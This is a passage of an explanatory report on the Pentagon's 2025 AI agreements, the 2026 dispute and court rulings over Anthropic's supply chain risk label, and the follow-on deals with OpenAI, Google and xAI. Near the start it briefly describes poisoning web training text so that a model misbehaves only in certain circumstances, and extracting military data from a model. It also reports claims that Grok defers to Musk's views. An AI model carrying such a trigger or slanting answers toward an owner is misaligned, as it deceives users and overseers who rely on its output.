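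Khlaaf objected to the awards themselves, saying that proper risk assessments usually take much longer than these awards had taken and that the department had recently cut its operational testing office in half. She acknowledged that some research projects don't need such assessments, but argued that these did because the CDAO had said they would address critical national security challenges.

Shanahan's position suits a prototype better. Nobody can fully test an AI agent before deciding what it will do, and the agreements were partly meant to find that out. But some of the dangers Khlaaf described arise during the experiments. If a company trains a model further on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. An adversary could also plant material in the web text that models learn from, so that a model misbehaves only in particular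 circumstances. A prototype that uses real military data needs protection against both before the work begins.

Khlaaf thought that even using AI for office work could be harmful, because an error in an administrative task can pass into an intelligence assessment and then into a decision that gets civilians killed. She gave no example of this happening, but it is plausible wherever people reuse AI-written summaries without checking them.

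Anthropic was the only company to defend its product to DefenseScoop. A company official, citing public rankings, said Claude models were the most resistant to attempts to trick them into breaking their rules and the least likely to invent facts. Those rankings do not test performance on military tasks, though they may be useful for choosing a supplier. The official gave no details of any testing with or for the department.

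Outsiders also knew little about which tasks the models would have to pass tests for. Responsible Statecraft's *Grok's latest gig?* asked what the contracts might involve in warfighting. Its reporter feared that false output there could cause battlefield errors and deaths. A defense official answered that the department would "not further elaborate on mission-specific use cases at this time".

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected instead that the models carried ideological bias, and it was most worried about Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic trains Claude with a published "constitution", a list of principles for its answers. Some of these draw on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes rights to social protection and paid holidays. Another is that Claude should prefer answers less likely to offend people from a "less industrialized, rich, or capitalistic nation".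 Reason argued that a model used by the US military should put American values first.

The article makes a technical error in contrasting the constitution with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Anthropic's method uses both, with an AI model judging answers against the principles. More importantly, Reason gave no example of Claude slanting an answer about defense. It noted that the government versions of Claude reportedly had looser guardrails and that Anthropic had not published the principles for those versions, so the public version might not behave like the one the military would get.

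Mittelsteadt considered xAI the bigger problem because Anthropic had at least disclosed its principles. He cited reports that Grok seemed to defer to Musk's judgment on certain issues. Those reports are closer to evidence of bias than a list of training principles is, because they describe how the model behaved in use.

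## What became of the four agreements?

By September 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had deals to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and staff could use all three companies' models on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon was phasing out Anthropic, which it had labeled a national security risk after the company refused to allow some lawful military uses of Claude. Anthropic's 2025 agreement has probably ended, though no public notice confirms it.

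### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. The instruction is in a passage on responsible AI whose heading includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

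Anthropic's usage policy for defense work was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. Lin's account supports thezvi's claim that the limits predated the dispute. However, she was describing the policy accepted by companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, which may differ from the text of the July 2025 agreement.

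### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks but kept two. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described them as exceptions for "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons".

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people, but until recently it could not have read them all.

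Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, gave a more concrete reason. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation. But the Pentagon would have had to call only for the two uses it said it did not want, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions.

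Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts use of its products in defense work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, since the first implies that buying Claude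 is dangerous and the second that the military needs it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Anthropic offered to help the department switch suppliers without disrupting its operations. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

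The talks nevertheless continued for several days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

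The San Francisco case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress wrote the law because it was concerned about attacks through the global technology supply chain, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

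On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new version before approving it. By the end, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models and was arguing mainly that it could not trust the company.

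Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also found that the government should have let the company respond before acting. Her ruling covered the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

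In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that the law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. They read this as requiring no bad motive, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

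The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but said that the company still shaped Claude's behavior whenever it trained a new version, and that the military could not use old versions forever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas also raised the possibility that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

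Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", read alongside nearby words such as "sabotage", requires deliberate subversion and deception. In her view Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

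The different definitions explain much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Congress had given only the D.C. Circuit the power to review designations under the 2018 act.

They do not explain the disagreement over the Constitution. Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts, which may account for some of the difference. On fair process, the majority held that urgency justified acting before Anthropic could respond, and that the company had since had that chance but had not changed Hegseth's mind.

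The majority's reading fits the words "any person", but it is very broad, because most software companies write the next version of their product and set terms for using it. The argument about future versions is also weaker if the Pentagon tests each version before using it, as Lin found it does.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the government's favor. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small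 sample.

### Is Anthropic's 2025 agreement still in force?

The Pentagon probably ended its agreement with Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits, states that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the formal notice of 4 March. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* also reports that the Pentagon terminated the $200 million contract, but places the termination before the designation.

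No termination notice for the agreement has surfaced. It is unlikely to have simply lapsed, since its listed end date is July 2027.

A win in court might not restore Anthropic's work with the Pentagon. When Lin first blocked the government's actions in March, she said her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. Because the Pentagon committed so little money at the award, even an agreement that formally remained in force could be worth very little to the company.

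### Moving classified work off Claude

The Pentagon had a lot of Anthropic technology to replace. The military had used Claude mainly through Palantir's software. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the department also used Anthropic's technology under the $200 million pilot, to analyze imagery and other intelligence data. The Intercept, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. The six-month phase-out allowed some continued use, and Anthropic offered its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required.

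In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. Lin's order of 26 March blocked one designation, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other, and the removal continued.

The department was late moving its classified work off Anthropic. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Palantir work had moved months earlier. It is unclear whether the department met the new date.

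Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute. The department had signed four suppliers in July 2025, so this reliance suggests that the prototypes had done little by early 2026 to give classified users a choice. Michael also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He was defending his own decision, and Vincent reports no test results from him.

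### OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified networks

OpenAI reached its classified-network agreement on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The deal amended the 2025 agreement and came after the disputed modification P00003. In it, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard.

OpenAI planned to enforce its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions partly by technical means. The models would run only in the cloud, with safety controls that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. The National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use the service.

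OpenAI argued that the cloud rule prevents fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. The rule would stop a drone from carrying its own copy of the model. It would do less to stop a cloud system from choosing targets and sending them to a drone over a data link, so the contract's wording still matters.

The company also said that its limits would still apply if the law changed, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not for the laws and policies that determine when the clause on human control applies.

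These terms make the case against Anthropic harder to understand. Michael warned in his memo that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safety controls on a live military system, which is more control than Anthropic had over Claude once it was deployed. The clearer difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause and tied most of its contractual limits to existing law, while Anthropic wanted two limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms.

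Less is known about Google and xAI, because the papers released in September did not include their classified-network deals. The Intercept describes these deals as follow-ups that put tools developed since summer 2025 onto classified networks. Both companies were part of a wider announcement on 1 May, with xAI appearing as Musk's SpaceX, which had acquired it in February.

Reports differ on whether seven or eight companies signed in May. Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) lists seven: the six in its headline and Reflection, an AI startup. Other accounts add Oracle, which most likely joined the list after the first reports came out.

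Grok's classified access revived the objections raised in 2025. In March 2026 Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth about the access, citing concerns about Grok from within federal agencies. Her July complaint suggests that she got no satisfactory answer to this letter either.

### ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude off the portal. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

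The new versions are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok came from Starshield AI, named after SpaceX's business with government customers.

This still falls short of the agentic workflows the Pentagon wanted in 2025. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or let the official build agents. The official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do four hours of government work with it in 20 minutes. Other users may have had more access, since CDAO staff were in Hawaii in July training sailors to build AI agents.

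### Which deployments came from the 2025 agreements?

OpenAI's classified deployment has the best-documented link to the July 2025 agreements, because the contract papers show it as an amendment to the company's original agreement. For Google and xAI, the link is probable but relies on The Intercept's description. The public record does not show whether the GenAI.mil products came through the same agreements or through separate purchases.

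| Deployment | Date | Link to the 2025 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Palantir's software | Before the July 2025 award | Separate deal |
| Claude for imagery and intelligence analysis | In use by March 2026 | Part of the 2025 pilot |
| OpenAI on classified networks | 27 February 2026 | Amendment to the 2025 agreement |
| Google and xAI on classified networks | Announced 1 May 2026 | Probably follow-ups |
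| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle on classified networks | May 2026 | Separate deals |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | Unclear |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | 31 August 2026 | Unclear |

Anthropic's remaining work with the government was also separate. In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon declared the company a risk, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.
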